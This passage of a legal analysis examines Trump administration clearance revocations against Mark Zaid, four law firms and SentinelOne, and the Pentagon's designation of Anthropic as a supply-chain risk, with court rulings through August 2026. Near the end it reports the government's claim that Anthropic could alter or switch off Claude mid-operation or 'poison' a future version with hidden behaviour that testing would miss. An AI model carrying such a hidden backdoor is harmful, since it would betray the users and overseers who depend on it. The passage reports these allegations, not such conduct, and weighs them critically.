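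Motive is the hardest of these issues because judging it can require a court to reassess the security decision itself. If the government says it would have revoked the engineer's clearance anyway because of her brother, the judge can reject that defence only by deciding how serious a risk the brother posed.

Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, a nuclear physicist who lost his clearance after criticising American foreign policy and the FBI, lost his case because of that problem. In *El-Ganayni v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2010), the Third Circuit accepted that it had jurisdiction over his constitutional claims. But it held that he could not prove retaliation, because the department was entitled to respond that it had sufficient security reasons, which no judge could review.

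Zaid can answer that because the memorandum gave no security reason specific to him, a judge can find that Trump retaliated without weighing his motive against anything else. The law firms can make the same argument. Its weakness is that it rewards an official who gives a reason, even a poor one. The government can also reply that requiring a president to give a reason would already interfere with his authority over secrets.

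The D.C. Circuit recognized an exception to the limits on judicial review in *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012). An FBI employee claimed that colleagues had retaliated against him by reporting him to the bureau's security division. The court allowed the claim only if they had reported information they knew to be false, because a judge can decide whether someone lied without deciding whether the person they lied about is a security risk. This exception would help a person whose supervisor invented an accusation, but not one whose supervisor found and reported a real but trivial fault.

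In the case of Frank Kendall, Biden's secretary of the Air Force, the government gave a reason. Kendall had expressed concern in newspapers about how quickly the administration was modifying a jet donated by Qatar for the president's use. On August 7, 2026, a Pentagon spokesman announced online that Kendall had lost his access to classified information for disclosing secrets about the plane's capabilities. Kendall denied the accusation and hired Zaid, according to the Associated Press' *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026).

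According to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026), Zaid says the online post was the only contact from the department, which has not told Kendall what he supposedly disclosed or sent him the usual statement of reasons. Kendall therefore has a good argument about procedure. His retaliation claim would be harder than Zaid's, because leaking secrets is an obvious reason to revoke a clearance, and a judge would have to examine the alleged leak to decide whether it was the real reason. In August, Zaid was planning to include Kendall in a larger lawsuit with others who have lost clearances since January 2025. The ruling in Zaid's own appeal will largely determine how much of that lawsuit a court can hear.

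### The appeal the government almost dropped

The government asked the D.C. Circuit to hear Zaid's case quickly and to pause the law firms' appeals until it had decided his. Zaid, who had his clearance back, opposed the faster schedule. The court granted the faster schedule but also ordered that the same panel hear his case and the firms' appeals.

The government wanted Zaid's case decided first, probably because it could then use a win as precedent against the firms. His case was the most like *Lee*, and it involved no threats to clients or restrictions on entering buildings. Hearing the cases together meant the judges would consider the clearance argument alongside the rest of Trump's campaign against lawyers.

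On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department told the court that it planned to drop the four law firm appeals, which would have left all four judgments in place. The next day it asked to withdraw that request, and it filed its opening brief on March 6. Kambli, who signed the filings, did not respond to questions about the change, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal*. The firms pointed out the reversal in their March 27 briefs, but it does not establish that the department's lawyers thought the orders were indefensible, since there are other reasons to drop an appeal, including cost and the risk of a bad precedent.

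### Five sections or one punishment

In its opening brief, the government described the case as one about courts "encroaching on the constitutional power of the President". It listed separate subjects that he was entitled to address, including racial discrimination and national security risks. This framing supported its later request, in April, that the judges consider each section separately, as Knezevich (2026) describes in *DOJ Urges DC Circ. To Revive Trump EOs Targeting Firms*.

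The government defends each section on different grounds, so a judge who considers the sections separately might, for example, accept its reliance on *Lee* for the clearance suspensions but reject its other defences.

The firms want the court to treat each order as a single punishment rather than rule separately on whether a president may suspend a clearance or order a discrimination inquiry. They argue that Trump imposed the measures in each order together and for the same reason. Their lawyer, Paul Clement, solicitor general under President George W. Bush, said Trump's aim was "let's hurt them everywhere we can".

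As an analogy, suppose a mayor is angry about a café owner's letters to the newspaper. On the same day, he orders a health inspection, cancels her outdoor seating permit and tells city staff to eat elsewhere. He could lawfully do each for a good reason, but doing all three together is strong evidence that he had a bad one. However, if the inspector had already found rats in the kitchen, it would be odd for a judge to stop the inspection because the permit decision was spiteful.

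The example suggests that separating the sections helps the government only where it has an independent reason for one of them. Judge Bates separated them in Jenner's case and found no such reason for any of them. The government would therefore benefit mainly from separating out sections that a court cannot review or that agencies have not yet put into effect, which is why the clearance section matters so much to the appeal. If *Lee* bars the judges from hearing a challenge to a clearance suspension, describing the suspension as part of a larger punishment may not let them hear it.

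Outside groups overwhelmingly supported the firms. Law360 counted 239 former judges and 21 states among those that filed briefs, along with numerous bar associations and members of Congress. Its reports mention no outside brief for the government. The number of supporters has little bearing on the law, but a few of the briefs added arguments that the firms had less reason to develop:

- Former officials of the EEOC argued that the orders were inconsistent with how Congress intended the commission to operate. This matters most if the judges consider Section 4 separately.
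- The Washington Legal Foundation, which usually argues for free markets and limited government, asked the court to strike down the orders in full. Its lawyer Zac Morgan said that "Markets and Madison point in the same direction", in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Urges D.C. Circuit to Strike Down Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms* (2026).
- Eighteen scholars described the orders as a symptom of a weakening democracy, according to States United.

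The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a joint brief in Zaid's case with three other groups, including the conservative Rutherford Institute, according to the Knight Institute's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026).

### The argument of May 14, 2026

The panel consisted of Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan and Judge Cornelia Pillard, both Obama appointees, and Judge Neomi Rao, a Trump appointee who had worked in his first administration. The court allotted each side 20 minutes, but the hearing lasted more than two hours, according to *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* (Curriden, 2026).

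Kambli spent much of his time on *Lee*. Srinivasan and Pillard asked whether a president could deny clearances to a group he disliked, or to people of a particular race. Kambli answered that a court could not review the decision, even if the president had excluded all Asians, Hispanics, Catholics or Jews. He said the same of someone who lost a clearance for refusing to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*.

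Kambli argued that no judge could strike down these revocations, even if they were unconstitutional. The victim would have to seek help from Congress or wait for a new president. This position was unattractive, but he had good reason not to make an exception. If judges can find that a president revoked a clearance because of someone's race, they have a workable way to examine motive, and Kambli would have needed to explain why they could not also examine political retaliation.

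Clement replied that *Lee* concerned decisions about specific people, not the entire staff of several firms. One Perkins Coie lawyer had received a clearance on February 12, 2025, after an exhaustive individual review. About three weeks later, Trump ordered it suspended, along with the clearances of colleagues who were about to serve as military reservists. Clement said sarcastically that perhaps the president had worked faster than everyone else and considered all 13 guidelines for every clearance holder. He also argued that the government relied entirely on the claim that courts could not review the suspensions because it had no defence of them on their merits.

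That last criticism is partly fair, but the government's silence on the merits cannot settle whether *Lee* applies. If the government is right about justiciability, it doesn't need a defence on the merits.

Rao questioned whether precedent left the court any room to resolve the clearance dispute. Her doubt is reasonable even for a judge who dislikes the orders, since nobody in *Greenberg* asked a court to restore a clearance. Zaid's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, also faced questions about reviewability and retaliation. He had the harder case because the president had named Zaid, so the reply that *Lee* concerned only specific people does not work for him.

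The judges also asked about the difference between "national security" and "national interest". A ruling based on that difference would let the court avoid a larger decision about *Egan*. It would cover Zaid too, because Trump used the phrase "national interest" about him.

On the rest of the orders, Kambli argued that the First Amendment does not protect a law firm's commercial associations, including its hiring choices. Clement disputed the distinction in an exchange with Pillard, according to *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument* (Morgan, 2026). Even if Kambli is right about hiring, his argument doesn't address much of the case, because Trump also objected to lawsuits the firms had brought and arguments they had made in court. The Supreme Court has treated litigation for political causes as protected expression since *NAACP v. Button* in 1963.

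Most observers thought the hearing had gone badly for the government. Bloomberg Government reported that James Pearce of the Washington Litigation Group thought the government's best chances were a dissent by Rao or a ruling that revived only the clearance section. Walter Olson of the libertarian Cato Institute expected the firms to win. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, and most of these commentators were critics of the orders. Bloomberg Government also predicted a ruling within weeks, which did not happen.

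### What could survive

The table sets out the main possible outcomes. It leaves out Section 1, which contains only Trump's accusations.

| Possible ruling | Section 2: clearances | Section 3: contractors | Section 4: discrimination inquiry | Section 5: buildings, meetings and hiring | Zaid's injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts may review both kinds of revocation, and the orders fall as a whole | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Stands |
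| *Lee* covers named individuals but not a whole firm | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Probably falls |
| Courts may not review any revocation, whatever the motive | Revived | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Falls |
| Courts may review revocations, but must consider each section separately | Blocked | Blocked | Could revive | Could partly revive | Stands |
| The government wins on everything | Revived | Revived | Revived | Revived | Falls |

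The judges could combine these outcomes, for example by refusing to review clearances and reviving Section 4. A complete government victory looks unlikely because *Egan* and *Lee* do not cover contracts, and Section 3 resembles the pressure on third parties that the Supreme Court condemned in *Vullo*.

The second outcome would be a natural compromise, because the judges could leave *Lee* intact for individuals and still reject a blanket suspension. But it would give a president an incentive to list a firm's employees by name, since that might survive in court when suspending the entire staff's clearances would not. Ali's approach avoids this result because the court would ask whether anyone had actually assessed the person.

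If the court refuses to review any revocation, the clearance suspensions could take effect without a new order from Trump, because he has never withdrawn the existing orders. The part of Section 2 that withdrew government services, such as secure reading rooms, would probably remain blocked, since it does not involve deciding who should have a clearance, but a lawyer with a suspended clearance would have little use for such a room.

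The immediate harm to the firms would be modest, because few of their employees held clearances. But future presidents would know that they could revoke clearances at any firm without having to justify it in court. For a company whose main business is classified work, that could be worse than losing a few contracts.

An argument about timing would help the government most on Sections 4 and 5. It could say that a discrimination inquiry is not yet a punishment, and repeat its argument, which Howell rejected, that the challenge to Section 5 came too early. The hiring ban would be harder to revive this way because it did not depend on further guidance.

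The appeals judges could agree with Bates on Section 1 and remove the part of Howell's injunction that bars agencies from using Trump's accusations, while upholding the rest.

The losing side could ask the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court to take the case. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, expected the government to go to the Supreme Court if it lost, while Stephen Gillers of New York University doubted the justices would hear it. If the government won on clearances and the Supreme Court declined the case, Zaid and the firms would have no remedy. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has already taken a broad view of *Egan*. As a D.C. Circuit judge, he dissented in *Rattigan* because he thought the majority had allowed too much review of the clearance process.

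## SentinelOne: clearances suspended at a technology company over one employee

When Trump revoked Chris Krebs's security clearance on April 9, 2025, he also suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne, a California company that sells security software. He did not accuse any of the colleagues of wrongdoing. Krebs was the company's chief intelligence and public policy officer at the time. Revoking Mark Zaid's clearance had directly hurt only Zaid and his clients, because Zaid runs his own law practice.

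Trump appointed Krebs in 2018 to lead the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect American networks and election systems. Days after the 2020 election, CISA released a joint statement calling the election the "most secure in American history" and reporting no evidence that any voting system had lost or changed votes (CBS News, *Chris Krebs, ex-head of cybersecurity agency targeted by Trump*). Trump fired Krebs on Twitter that month.

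### What the memorandum ordered

In the White House memorandum *Addressing Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship*, Trump told agency heads to revoke any active clearance Krebs held. Krebs did not say whether he still had one, according to Zero Day's *Trump Signs Memorandum Revoking Security Clearance of Former CISA Director Chris Krebs*. Trump also told the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and other agencies to suspend the clearances of people at "entities associated with Krebs, including SentinelOne". The suspensions would last while officials reviewed whether the clearances were "consistent with the national interest", and he set no deadline.

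Trump did not define "associated" or name any other organisation. Read literally, the phrase covered every cleared employee of SentinelOne, including people who had never met Krebs. The text left unclear whether it also covered CBS News, where he was an analyst, or even Microsoft, where he had worked until 2017.

On paper, Krebs also had more rights than his SentinelOne colleagues, even though Trump had accused him of serious misconduct. People whose clearances are revoked, as his was, usually have a right to written reasons and an appeal, but that right does not cover suspensions like his colleagues'.

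In the memorandum, Trump also told the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to review Krebs's time in government, including whether he had disclosed classified information, and to evaluate everything CISA had done over the previous six years. Krebs had led the agency for only about the first 19 months of that period. The two officials were to send Trump a joint report with recommendations, again with no deadline.

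Unlike the law firm orders, the memorandum did not mention contracts, access to buildings or the company's customers. The same day, Trump signed a similar memorandum against Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security official who had criticised him under a pseudonym. That memorandum suspended clearances at organisations associated with Taylor, including the University of Pennsylvania (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks Associated with Miles Taylor*, 2025).

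### The administration's reasons and the critics' reply

Trump accused Krebs of using CISA to censor Americans. He wrote that the agency had pressured social media companies to suppress conservative views, hidden the Hunter Biden laptop controversy from the public and skewed the debate about COVID-19. He also complained that Krebs had "falsely and baselessly denied" that the 2020 election was rigged. He concluded that people who "engage in or support" such conduct must not have access to the nation's secrets. *President Donald J. Trump Addresses Risks from Chris Krebs and Government Censorship* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the memorandum, presents the action as a matter of loyalty to the country over "personal or partisan agendas".

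Some conservatives welcomed the memorandum as part of a wider effort to get the government out of policing speech. The Federalist's *Trump's Next Target In Dismantling The Censorship Complex Is CISA* (2025) urged Congress to put the administration's policies into law so that a later president could not reverse them.

The complaint about social media has some basis. In 2023 a federal appeals court found that CISA had probably violated the First Amendment by pushing platforms to restrict posts about elections. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) because the plaintiffs had not shown that officials had caused their injuries. It did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. The complaint about the election is much weaker. Trump's campaign and its allies lost dozens of lawsuits over the result, and his attorney general, William Barr, rejected the claims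 of widespread fraud.

The accusations against Krebs concern what he did at CISA five years earlier, so even if they were all true, they would not explain the suspensions at SentinelOne. Reuters' *Cybersecurity industry falls silent as Trump turns ire on SentinelOne* (2025) noted that Trump gave no evidence for his accusations and did not explain what the company had to do with them. The only apparent link is the word "support", if employing Krebs counts as supporting his conduct at CISA.

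Michael Daniel, president of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, told Reuters that punishing a company because the president disliked one of its employees was the kind of "weaponization" of government that Trump claimed to be fighting. Trump accused Krebs of using official power to make private companies punish speech, but was himself using that power against a company that employed Krebs, whose speech he disliked.

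### What happened to SentinelOne

SentinelOne responded the same day with *An Official Statement in Response to the April 9, 2025 Executive Order* (2025), which called the White House "a crucial collaborator" and promised to cooperate with any review. Fewer than 10 SentinelOne employees held clearances, and only where the government required them for securing its systems, so the company expected no material effect on its business. The statement did not defend Krebs or criticise the memorandum, which it described as concerning his earlier government job.

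The company had more than 2,700 employees at the end of April, so fewer than four in a thousand had clearances. An Israeli business newspaper reported "at least 10" cleared staff, but the company's own written figure is more reliable.

SentinelOne's shares fell 7 percent on April 10. Other security companies' shares fell less, which suggests the memorandum caused some of the drop, but a single day's trading cannot show how much.

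Krebs resigned on April 16, a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He told colleagues he was leaving "effective immediately" and that the decision was "mine alone", according to CRN's *Krebs Leaves SentinelOne Amid Trump Administration Fight*. He called it "my fight, not the company's" and said it would need his full attention. Chief executive Tomer Weingarten told staff that Krebs left with the company's "full respect", according to Axios' *Ex-Trump cyber official leaves private sector role to fight DOJ probe* (2025).

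The company's accounts show no obvious damage. SentinelOne's *Form 10-Q* (2025) reports revenue of $229 million for the quarter that ended on April 30, 23 percent more than a year earlier. That is weak evidence, because the memorandum was in force for only the last three weeks of the quarter and the company spreads subscription revenue over one to three years. A better reason to expect little damage is that sales to governments had never been a significant part of its revenue.

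In the same quarter, three SentinelOne products won approval at the high level of FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for federal use (SiliconANGLE, 2025). FedRAMP covers unclassified systems, so a company with very few cleared employees can sell a lot of software to agencies.

SentinelOne changed the risk warnings it gives investors. Its *Form 10-K* for the year to January 2025, published before the memorandum, warned that an agency might refuse to grant it "certifications or clearance" and that this could harm its reputation. Its report for the April quarter added the suspension or revocation of "corporate or individual security clearances", including by executive order, and listed "loss of sales" among the possible results. The *Form 10-K* for the year to January 2026 kept that wording. The company's lawyers evidently thought the risk was still worth disclosing nine months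 after Krebs had left. Companies write these warnings to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the change does not mean that SentinelOne lost any sales.

The administration does not appear to have announced the result of its clearance review, and SentinelOne does not appear to have announced that its employees got their clearances back. The investigation of Krebs continued after he resigned. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security confirmed that it had cancelled his membership of Global Entry, a programme that speeds approved travellers through border checks, because he was "under active investigation", CBS News reported.

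### How colleagues' clearances put pressure on a firm

Losing fewer than 10 clearances could still matter to a company of SentinelOne's size. If a government system requires a cleared person to maintain it, and only two employees can do that work, suspending their clearances stops it. The company could not simply hire replacements who already had clearances, because the suspension would also cover them once they joined an entity associated with Krebs.

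SentinelOne could change only its association with Krebs. If it parted with him, it would lose a senior executive and some respect among security professionals, but keeping him meant a continuing dispute with the White House that could get worse. Trump had not threatened the company's contracts or its FedRAMP approvals, but he had already shown in the law firm orders that he was willing to target contracts.

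The memorandum could also affect officials who had nothing to do with clearances. A purchasing officer choosing between two similar security products has an easy reason to avoid the one whose maker the president has just named. Globes' *Trump targets SentinelOne exec in act of revenge* (2025), published the day after the memorandum, doubted that SentinelOne could sign new agreements with federal agencies while it employed Krebs. Krebs left before anyone could test that prediction.

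The suspensions also put pressure on Krebs, because his colleagues would have remained shut out of their work if he had stayed. By resigning, he spared the company from having to choose between him and them. There is no public evidence that SentinelOne asked him to go, and his explanation that he needed to concentrate on the investigation is plausible. But he clearly thought Trump had aimed at the company in order to reach him. Warminsky reports in *Chris Krebs leaves SentinelOne after Trump memo, saying ‘this is my fight’* that Krebs told the Wall Street Journal the government was "pulling its levers to punish dissent" by going after "corporate relationships".

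Krebs's resignation did not protect his next employer. Because Trump wrote "entities associated with Krebs", any company that hired him afterwards might have its own employees' clearances suspended. If a defence consultancy with 3,000 cleared employees had considered hiring him that summer, it would almost certainly have chosen someone else, because its classified work could have stopped the day he started. The threat is therefore greatest at the firms where a former security official would be most likely to look for work. SentinelOne could withstand it unusually easily because it had only a handful of clearances.

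The men Trump complained about at the law firms Jenner & Block and WilmerHale had already left, so neither firm could satisfy him by dismissing anyone. SentinelOne could dismiss its employee, so giving in was easier for the company and easier to present as an ordinary departure.

### Why other security companies stayed silent

Reuters asked 33 of the largest American cybersecurity companies and three industry groups about Trump's action. Only Daniel's Cyber Threat Alliance commented on it. Microsoft declined to comment, and CrowdStrike did not respond. Rubrik, where Krebs had sat on an advisory board, said only that the board had been inactive since 2023.

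Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, told Reuters that she did not think companies could respond together because "the risk is just too high". An executive who asked not to be named pointed out that Krebs was famous and had served in Trump's administration, and asked what would happen to less prominent people if Trump was willing to crush him.

These explanations make sense for companies that sell to the government. A company that spoke up for SentinelOne would take on some of SentinelOne's risk for very little gain, and competitors would gladly take its federal customers. But not everyone in the field accepted this as an excuse. In a post quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, Jen Easterly, who succeeded Krebs at CISA, wrote that leaders who failed to stand up for people punished for telling the truth were "not leading" but "calculating".

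Individuals were more willing than companies to object publicly. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called on security professionals to back Krebs and SentinelOne as many lawyers had backed Perkins Coie. In an open letter, EFF (2025) and its cosignatories asked the administration to restore the SentinelOne employees' clearances and drop the investigation of Krebs. More than 30 professionals and academics signed, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts issue response to Trump order targeting Chris Krebs, SentinelOne*. They argued that security researchers would now fear for their livelihoods if their findings contradicted the president. Such fear is a particular problem in security, where people are paid to report weaknesses that their customers may not want to hear about.

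The industry did speak out in a later dispute. In June 2026 more than 40 security leaders, including Moussouris and the chief executive of Sophos, publicly opposed a government action against an Anthropic model, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). They were defending a tool that their own field used, which probably made it easier to speak.

### Why the memorandum never reached a judge

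Trump signed the Krebs memorandum on the same day as his order against Susman Godfrey. Within a week, Susman Godfrey sued and a judge blocked most of that order. In the same week, SentinelOne promised to cooperate and Krebs resigned. Neither Krebs nor the company appears to have challenged the memorandum in court.

SentinelOne had less reason to sue than the law firms did. It expected no material loss, whereas Perkins Coie had feared for its survival. A lawsuit would also have kept SentinelOne in the news as an opponent of a government it wanted to sell to. The law firms litigate for a living, and those known for fighting the government in court could protect that reputation by suing.

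A lawsuit would have had some strengths, because Trump had suspended the whole company's clearances at once, relied on the "national interest" and published his reasons, all of which helped the law firms. Whether a court can review such suspensions is the issue in Zaid's appeal. Even if it can, two parts of the case would have been harder to win.

The best-known complaint against Krebs concerned a statement his agency made while he ran it. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties. The government could have argued that this rule covered Krebs's work at CISA. Krebs could have replied that *Garcetti* lets the government manage its own staff, and that he had been a private citizen for more than four years.

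In a First Amendment challenge, SentinelOne would have had to show that its own conduct was protected. The law firms could point to the lawsuits they had filed as well as the people they had hired. SentinelOne had only hired Krebs, so the government's argument in the law firm appeals that the First Amendment does not cover hiring choices would have been central to any suit the company brought.

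## Anthropic: a frontier AI company labelled a supply-chain risk

SentinelOne expected no material loss and did not go to court. Anthropic estimated that the government's action against it could cost billions of dollars in 2026 alone, and it sued ten days after President Trump announced the action. Anthropic also had more speech of its own to cite than SentinelOne did, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued publicly with the Defense Department. But Anthropic sold to the government, and the dispute began over the terms of sale. The government could therefore argue that it was a customer turning down a product, which it could not plausibly argue about the law firms.

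### What the government bought

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, a Biden appointee to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, set out the largely undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used models called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. In July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help it adopt AI. A month later Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency, to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government. The company also held a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting.

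Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical way to enforce the policy.

Amodei explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also thought that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The concern about reliability might no longer apply as models improve, but the limit on surveillance reflects a view about what the law should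 allow, and the department did not want a supplier making that judgement.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put similar wording in all its AI contracts. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if they could not agree.

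### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

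The two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Claude is a danger and the other that the military cannot do without it. They are not strictly contradictory, because a buyer can depend on a product and distrust its maker. But Hegseth said nothing at the meeting about Claude being insecure.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and told every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Agencies such as the Defense Department would have six months to phase it out. Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out.

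A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and directed his department to designate it a supply-chain risk. He added that nobody who did business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026), written for clients of Willkie, one of the settling firms, points out that neither man cited a law. Hegseth's ban went further than the contractor-disclosure clause in the law firm orders, which required contractors to report their business with a firm but did not forbid it. Read literally, the ban would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude to answer its airline customers' emails.

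Michael then wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determinations on March 3. The department's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, a period that ended in early September. Michael was still negotiating on March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, when he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

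### Who stopped using Claude

Some civilian agencies acted within hours. GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI service, and the government's personnel office blocked access. An internal State Department message gave instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage market, also stopped using Anthropic's models, although it has no military operations that the company's restrictions could affect.

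Government use never stopped entirely. After Lin blocked the ban on March 26, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. By late April, according to press reports in the court record, NASA and the National Security Agency were starting to use it. The National Security Agency is part of the Defense Department, so one part of the department was apparently adopting the model while the rest was under orders to remove Anthropic's products. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued in its court papers that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

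Anthropic told Lin that the full ban would eliminate 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients tied to the department, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with worries about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic's own executives, and most concern feared rather than actual losses.

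The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had continued to grow. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had protected the company during those months. Her reasoning is persuasive for the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which she had blocked, but the injunction did not cover a parallel exclusion from the Pentagon's own purchases. The growth therefore suggests that Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon as a customer, and that the measures aimed at its other customers were the greater threat.

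Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief*. OpenAI announced its deal at about the time the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, and Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, and 38 people working in AI told Lin that the ban would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks.

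The technology industry had mostly kept quiet about SentinelOne, but several of its trade associations filed briefs for Anthropic. Their members were having to rebuild products that contained Claude, and feared that the department could treat them the same way without warning. The D.C. Circuit's docket also lists briefs for Anthropic from 149 former judges, former heads of the military services, and a group of Catholic theologians, and one for the government from a fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

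### The two exclusion laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes that let officials keep risky technology out of government systems. Congress passed the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it worried that a global supply chain left military networks open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives civilian agencies a similar power.

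| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Defense Department | Any executive agency, for its own purchases |
| Where the risk comes from | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct it covers | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Findings required | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
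| Notice to the supplier | None required by the statute | Advance notice and 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| What an exclusion reaches | National security systems and technology bought for them | The agency's technology purchases, including through subcontractors |
| Which court reviews it | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

Both laws require officials to inform Congress, and neither lets a defence secretary forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the excluded company. Under Section 3252, a contractor building a targeting system could not put Claude in it, but could still use Claude to plan its commercial sales. The rules under that section also exempt equipment that a contractor buys incidentally while doing defence work. The government eventually conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic had no basis in statute.

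The two laws have different routes to court (Mayer Brown, 2026), so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. One, in San Francisco, challenged the Section 3252 designation and the two social media posts. The other, filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, challenged the Section 4713 determination.

### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. She thought the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising the department's contracting position in the press, and called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (quoted in NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Her order restored the situation as it stood before February 27, but the department did not have to use Claude and could still switch to another supplier. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2, and both sides then asked that court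 to wait for the D.C. Circuit.

In her final ruling on August 27, Lin examined the security case in detail. Michael had written in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But once Anthropic delivers a finished model to the department or a contractor, it cannot reach, alter or switch off that copy, and the copy does not change by itself. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before deciding whether to install it.

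The government did not dispute any of this. On March 17 Michael had sworn that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from future updates. By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a new version in ways that testing would miss. The concern has some basis, since nobody can test a large model for every hidden behaviour. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model, and offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate.

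The department's remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was distrust, which Lin traced to the company's public statements. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic used the negotiations for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had worked with Anthropic for two years under the same restrictions without recording a supply-chain concern. The first threat of a designation came after the dispute reached the newspapers.

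Lin held that the *Umbehr* balancing test for contractors did not apply because a ban across every agency, combined with an order to private companies, was an exercise of governing power rather than a purchasing decision. She added that the government would have failed the test anyway. At the hearing, she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and he declined to answer yes or no.

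She also found these violations:

- **The definition.** Section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them, and she saw no basis for suspecting sabotage.
- **The required steps.** Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record discussed any. The department's rules also required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.
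- **Due process.** Anthropic had no chance to answer the technical claims before the designation, although it could have corrected them easily. Lin relied partly on *Hesai*, an August 18 decision in which the D.C. Circuit required advance notice for a company labelled a Chinese military firm.
- **The other agencies.** Eight civilian agencies had issued unlawful orders to stop using Claude. Five more had taken only interim steps, so Anthropic lost that claim against them.

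Anthropic also lost its broader claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because it had not developed the argument well enough. The government therefore never had to fully defend the claim that a president may tell every agency to stop buying from a company.

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

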